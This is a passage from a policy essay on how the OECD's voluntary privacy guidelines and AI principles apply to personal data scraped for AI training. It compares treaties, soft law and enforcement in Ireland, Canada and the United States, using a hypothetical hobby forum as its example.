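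If any country is slowing consensus, the United States is the natural suspect, because it has become hostile to international AI rules. In February 2025 it declined to sign the joint statement of the AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 named the OECD among the bodies that had proposed AI frameworks, and said that too many such efforts promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. White House adviser Michael Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026.

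American pressure has changed an OECD-led agreement on tax. In January 2026, a year after President Donald Trump disowned the deal, the negotiating countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from parts of the global minimum tax. A government this hostile to international rules has an obvious reason to prefer vague text on AI too, and the mutual agreement rule lets it insist on such text, but it is only an inference that it did so in the due diligence talks.

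### Would a treaty do better?

Supporters of binding law argue that voluntary principles leave people and companies uncertain, and that data now crosses borders too often for any country to manage alone. A treaty could oblige governments to help each other's regulators and to give people a remedy.

Talks between the European Union and the United States on police data show how hard it can be to agree on redress. By 2009 the two sides had agreed on common principles and preferred a binding agreement to soft law, but they still disagreed about redress. The EU wanted everyone in its territory to have access to a court, while the American Privacy Act of 1974 treated foreigners differently from citizens. They signed a binding agreement only in 2016, after Congress had given citizens of many European countries a limited right to sue. The negotiation supports the case for treaties because it led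 one side to change its law, but it took years and involved only two parties.

Larger treaties can take longer still. The Council of Europe's Convention 108+ opened for signature in October 2018 and needs 38 ratifications to enter into force. Kastlová counted 33 in a report submitted in September 2025. The original Convention 108 is in force, but countries must put it into effect through their own laws. Its clause on mutual assistance is so general that Kastlová found its practical scope hard to assess, and the convention had no requirement for independent regulators until a 2001 protocol added one.

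The Council of Europe's AI convention has a similar problem. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and Golpayegani and colleagues found none as of March 2026. Even in force, it would leave important gaps. It excludes national defence, governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and they can either apply its obligations directly to private companies or use other measures. Governments that insist on flexibility in a Recommendation tend to want it in a treaty too.

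The GDPR is much stronger than the OECD's voluntary approach because it requires regulators within the EU to cooperate. Cross-border cases have still been so slow that the EU passed another law. CADE's *EU adopts new procedural rules to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement* describes the law's common rules for complaints and binding deadlines for investigations. According to Mission Opérationnelle Transfrontalière's *A new regulation harmonising the cross-border application of data protection*, the new rules apply from 2 April 2027, nearly nine years after the GDPR took effect.

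Binding status therefore helps most when a text also gives a particular authority the power and duty to act. Competition law offers a more modest model than a world privacy treaty. Governments have signed bilateral agreements that let their competition authorities exchange information and assist each other's investigations, and companies often waive confidentiality so that regulators can discuss a merger. Kastlová recommends adapting both methods to privacy and copying an OECD toolkit that helps governments remove legal barriers to cooperation on consumer protection. The toolkit is a good argument for soft law because legislators can use it to identify which powers their regulators lack, though they still have to pass the laws.

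### Complaints without sanctions

The OECD already pairs voluntary guidelines for multinational companies with a binding duty on governments. A Decision of the OECD Council requires every adhering government to set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the guidelines and hears complaints about companies. Trade unions, campaign groups and affected people can file complaints. If the office accepts a complaint, it offers mediation and then publishes a statement on the outcome, which may include recommendations to the company.

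Privacy complaints can fit this system because the guidelines recommend that companies respect consumers' privacy, and governments added broader expectations on technology in 2023. OECD Watch encourages campaigners to cite the new AI guidance in such complaints. A complaint could reach a company that causes harm in a country with a weak privacy law, if an adhering government's office is willing to take the case.

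National Contact Points cannot fine a company, order it to delete data or force it into mediation. They also depend on the same governments that underfund privacy regulators. This makes them a poor substitute for an authority like the CNIL, but they offer more than the Privacy Guidelines or the AI Principles, which create no body to hear complaints. The OECD could adopt another Decision requiring such a body for those texts, if no member blocked it.

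## What do voluntary principles change for personal data used to train AI?

Suppose a developer copies ten years of public posts from a hobby forum to train a language model, without asking anyone's permission. Some members post under their own names. Others use nicknames but mention their town, employer or an illness, which may be enough to identify them. Posts by identifiable people are personal data under the Privacy Guidelines, even though anyone can read them.

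Posting under a nickname also protects people less than it used to. In its 2024 paper mapping the Privacy Guidelines to the AI Principles, the OECD cited research in which language models accurately inferred personal attributes from forum and social media posts at low cost.

### Five principles applied to one forum

Under the collection limitation principle, the developer should obtain the posts lawfully and fairly. Breaking into a members-only area would clearly fail that test, but copying a public page might not. The Guidelines call for the members' knowledge or consent only "where appropriate", and the developer could argue that contacting thousands of strangers is not appropriate. In 2024 the OECD took a stricter line, writing that the principles require collection "with the knowledge of the data subject", without the qualifier, and that accessible data is not automatically free to use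 for training. But it wrote this in a committee paper, which cannot amend a Council Recommendation, so the developer can still rely on the qualifier.

Under the OECD's purpose specification principle, a developer should state its purpose by the time it starts copying personal data, but how precise that purpose must be is less clear. "Training a language model" could lead to a translation tool, a companion chatbot or software that screens job applicants. The OECD Guidelines have no test for precision, whereas France's regulator, the CNIL, applies one under the GDPR. If a developer does not yet know how people will use a general-purpose model, the CNIL accepts the stated purpose only if it is precise enough, and the regulator gives examples.

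Use limitation looks like the strongest objection to scraping, because the members posted to discuss their hobby, but it may not rule scraping out. The OECD agrees that consent to one use does not necessarily cover AI training. However, the principle limits each data controller to the purposes specified for the data, and the forum and the developer are separate controllers. If the forum sold the posts for training, it would be disclosing them for a new purpose and would need the members' consent or legal authority. A developer that scrapes the posts can specify training as its purpose from the start and then keep to it. On this reading, selling the posts openly is harder to justify than scraping them without the forum's knowledge. One could instead argue that the members' original purpose still limits anyone who later obtains the posts, but the Guidelines do not settle the point.

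The openness principle is easier to satisfy, since a page on the developer's website describing its data might be enough. But a forum member who doesn't suspect that the developer has her posts has no reason to read that page, and the developer may be unable to write to her because it may have only her nickname. *Six crucial policy considerations for AI, data governance, and privacy*, a blog post about the OECD's 2024 paper, accepts that informing people in advance can be impossible. The Guidelines also don't make clear whether the developer should name the forum or can refer only to "publicly available sources", which would tell her very little.

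Individual participation is the most specific of the five principles, but it is hard to apply in practice when a member wants her posts corrected or erased. The developer has to find the posts in a huge unstructured dataset, and deleting them there does not remove what the model has already learned from them. The developer may also not have collected the posts itself. *The AI data scraping challenge*, an article on the OECD's AI website, notes that organisations such as Common Crawl make scraped data readily available to others. She may therefore have to pursue several organisations.

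The OECD asked, but did not answer, whether a developer should delete an entire model if there is no other way to correct false information about someone. Depending on the answer, a person's right to correction could require almost nothing of the developer or require it to delete the model.

### The same forum in Ireland, Canada and the United States

All three countries accept the Guidelines, but a member who objected to the scraping would have very different options in each.

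In Ireland she could complain to the Data Protection Commission, which enforces the GDPR. The developer would need a legal basis for using her posts, and companies usually claim a "legitimate interest" in training their models. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the interest must be legitimate, the personal data must be necessary for it, and her interests and rights must not outweigh it. The GDPR would give extra protection to any posts about her health.

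The EDPB also suggests practical measures, such as defining precisely what to collect, filtering out certain kinds of data and avoiding websites that clearly oppose scraping. The developer would not have to inform each member individually if that were impossible or took disproportionate effort. These guidelines are not final; the EDPB adopted them for consultation in July 2026, and comments closed on 30 October, according to Rijo (2026) in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*.

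The EDPB guidelines are soft law and, like the OECD's, leave a good deal to judgement. But the EDPB's interpret a binding law, and the regulators who wrote them can fine a developer or order it to erase data for breaking that law.

Canada's federal privacy law generally requires consent. Its exception for publicly available information covers only particular sources, such as telephone directories and some publications, not everything people can read online. In 2021 the federal Privacy Commissioner and the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta found that Clearview AI, an American company, had broken the law by scraping billions of photographs for facial recognition. The federal Commissioner could only make recommendations, while the provincial authorities issued orders. In 2025 an Alberta judge held that the province's exception for public information was so narrow that it violated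 freedom of expression. A forum member in Canada therefore has a stronger case than the Guidelines alone would give her, but how strong may depend on her province.

The United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy statute, as Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) note in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. If a forum promised never to share its members' posts and then sold them, that would be a fairly ordinary deception case. It is harder for the FTC to act against a scraper that promised the members nothing, because it would have to show that scraping caused substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by its benefits. When the FTC does have a case, the remedy can be severe. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company,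 delete algorithms developed with users' photographs.

State law may not help the member much. California's privacy law, for example, lets people ask companies to delete their data but excludes much of what they have made public themselves. The forum's owner might have a better claim than the people who wrote the posts. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the AI company had scraped its site in breach of its user agreement. Such a lawsuit could stop a scraper, but the owner could still license the same posts to another developer.

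### What the OECD has published on training data

In the 2021 review, governments decided not to revise the Privacy Guidelines. They valued the text's technology-neutral language and left AI to guidance under the AI Principles, which were then new. But experts consulted in the same review had pointed out that most AI principles mention privacy only in general terms. Privacy policymakers and AI policymakers could therefore each assume that the other's text covered scraping.

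The OECD's 2024 paper was an attempt to bring AI and privacy specialists together. Its most useful part shows how the two groups use the same words differently. AI specialists often take "fairness" to mean that a system does not produce biased results for particular groups. Privacy specialists take it to mean that an organisation handles people's data as they would reasonably expect. If the forum's posts came equally from men and women, that might help the developer with the first kind of fairness, but it would not help with the second.

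The paper sets no rule for scraping. The OECD acknowledged that there had been only "limited" discussion of how to align scraping with the Privacy Guidelines, and that nobody had yet thought collectively and in depth about how to apply individual rights to generative AI. It also wanted developers to have more data from more countries, partly to reduce bias. It concluded overall that AI developments are "mainly compatible" with privacy rules, which is hard to reconcile with the problems it describes for consent, openness and deletion.

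The OECD's *Mapping relevant data collection mechanisms for AI training* followed in 2025. It is a taxonomy that classifies practices without setting a standard for them. According to the OECD summary that Price (2025) reproduced in *Policy Paper*, it distinguishes between data that developers collect directly from people and organisations, such as chatbot conversations and voluntary donations, and data they obtain through third parties. The third-party group includes commercial licences, open datasets and scraping. The summary lists scraping under "non-commercial practices", presumably because the scraper pays nobody. That label might seem misleading to forum members when a company copies their posts to build a product.

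The taxonomy could still help lawmakers, who need consistent categories to write different rules for different kinds of data. A legislature might want to require consent for chatbot conversations, contract terms for licensed data and an opt-out for scraped posts. The OECD fairly describes the taxonomy as a basis for future analysis.

The OECD's AI website has more direct advice in *Guidelines for Scraping or Collecting Publicly Accessible Data* (May 2025). But these are an expert group's recommendations for avoiding intellectual property problems, and according to a disclaimer, they do not necessarily reflect the OECD's official views.

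### What companies report under the Hiroshima framework

The G7 code of conduct is more direct about training data than the AI Principles. The last of its 11 actions is for developers to implement "appropriate data input measures and protections for personal data and intellectual property". Companies can describe how they do this through the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025. The framework has seven themes, including risk management and content authentication, but none specifically for training data.

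The framework drew 25 reports in 2025 and another 31 between June and September 2026, according to *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026). The increase is encouraging, but the OECD had also simplified the form and opened it more widely to companies that use or supply AI without developing the models. Developers who scrape the web may therefore not be filing more reports.

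The best outside assessment is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), published in January by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It draws on the 24 reports available by late November 2025, a survey of 110 people in the AI field, and interviews with others. Nine reports came from Japan and seven from the United States, with the rest from Canada, Germany, Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. None came from France, so Mistral AI, the best-known European developer of language models, was missing. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could not take part, because participation was limited to organisations based in countries that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adhere to the AI Principles. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped to design the framework submitted a report.

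A forum member would not have learned much from the reports. Bogen and colleagues found that companies tended to say they had privacy policies but gave little detail about, for example, how they obscure personal information in training data. This was partly because many questions on the form asked whether a company did something, not how. Most companies also did not clearly distinguish what they already did from what they planned to do.

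The OECD's role was to receive, publish and analyse the reports, and outsiders had difficulty verifying the answers. Bogen and colleagues recommended that companies disclose whether anyone had independently audited parts of their reports, who had done it and what they had found. A company without an audit could still take part, but readers would know how far to trust its report.

Bogen and colleagues nonetheless consider the framework valuable. Preparing a report can help a company find gaps in its procedures and decide who is responsible for what. Business customers can use the reports when choosing a supplier. The flexible format also let very different organisations take part, including three with fewer than ten employees, but it made their reports hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages, and some covered particular models in detail while others described company-wide policy.

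Version 2.0, which the OECD launched in late May 2026, should make reports easier to compare. Several questions now combine tick-box answers with written explanations, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one applies it. However, tick-box answers are no easier to verify than written ones, and a developer that has scraped a forum can still choose not to report.

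### The case against scraping, and the replies

In their article *The Great Scrape* (2024), American law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that scraping personal data conflicts with nearly all the main principles of privacy law, including fairness, consent, transparency, purpose limits and data minimisation (collecting no more than necessary). In their view, scrapers have escaped scrutiny largely by acting as if public data were free to take. They do not want to ban all scraping, because search engines, archives and researchers depend on it.

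The forum example supports much of Solove and Hartzog's argument, but it is less conclusive under the OECD Guidelines than under stricter laws. The Guidelines qualify consent, allow a general notice and do not explicitly mention data minimisation, although the OECD says minimisation became standard as members put the Guidelines into practice. The argument is stronger under national laws that explicitly include minimisation.

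One reply is that privacy law already weighs scraping against other interests. The GDPR's legitimate interest test allows some training without consent if the developer limits the harm, so a scraped dataset that conflicts with the principles is not necessarily illegal. Another reply, which the Alberta judge partly accepted, is that people also have a right to use public information. Developers can also argue that excluding whole communities' posts may make models worse at serving those communities. These are good reasons not to ban scraping outright, but they do not excuse a developer that has done nothing to filter the posts or tell anyone.

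Privacy regulators do not consider public personal data free to take. Twelve authorities issued a joint statement on scraping in August 2023, and regulators followed it with a concluding statement in October 2024, after discussions with companies including Alphabet and Microsoft. According to DataGuidance's *International*, the concluding statement's main points are that publicly accessible personal information is subject to privacy law in most jurisdictions and that the websites hosting it have obligations too. The owner of an online forum, for example, might therefore have to protect its members from scrapers.

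In October 2023 the Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide network of privacy regulators, also stressed that data minimisation is hard to reconcile with massive, indiscriminate data collection for AI training. None of these statements is binding, but their signatories enforce privacy laws in their own jurisdictions, so a company can treat the statements as a warning about how regulators may interpret those laws.

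Civil society groups doubt that warnings are enough. In *Large language models and data protection* (2024), Privacy International complains that developers have trained models through indiscriminate scraping and struggle to comply with existing data rights because of how the models work. The complaint concerns compliance with binding law as well as gaps in it. A new treaty that repeated the right to erasure would not make it easier to remove one person's posts from a trained model.

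### Binding rules in practice

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises AI mostly through cooperation, backed by its legal powers. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes its AI supervision between 2021 and 2025 as a "voluntary, engagement-driven model", separate from formal inquiries, in which it tries to influence products before companies launch them in Europe. This is the regulator's own account, but a case involving Meta shows how the method can succeed. In June 2024 Meta postponed plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts after the regulator asked it to. The company went ahead in May 2025 with clearer notices and an easier way to object.

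Meta's users could opt out, but they still had no right to be asked first. Unlike our forum members, though, they were notified and could object before training began. Meta also had a stronger reason to cooperate than a company filling in an OECD form, because the same regulator could open an inquiry and fine it.

Formal enforcement has been slower and less certain. Italy's privacy authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, notified OpenAI of alleged GDPR breaches in January 2024 and fined it €15 million that December, partly for training on personal data without first identifying a proper legal basis. A court in Rome overturned the fine in 2026. The block had a more immediate effect, since OpenAI gave people more information and a way to object before the service returned about a month later. In Canada, the federal Commissioner and three provincial authorities began investigating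 ChatGPT in 2023 but did not report their findings until 2026, after OpenAI had released several new generations of models.

Legislators can also loosen a binding rule. In 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained in *AI* that EU member states had backed a change to the GDPR "creating massive loopholes for AI". Member states cannot change the GDPR without the European Parliament, and noyb is a campaign group with a firm position on the subject. Still, anyone who wants binding rules for training data has to persuade legislators of what the rules should permit, and keep defending those rules after they are adopted.

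The Council of Europe is meanwhile adding guidance to its data protection treaty. A draft of 26 August 2026 covers language models from training to retirement, and identifies uncontrolled intake of personal data as a risk when developers build a model. The treaty's committee planned to adopt the draft at its November plenary, according to *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026). Adoption would not give our forum member any new rights, because the draft only explains how the modernised treaty, Convention 108+, applies to language models.
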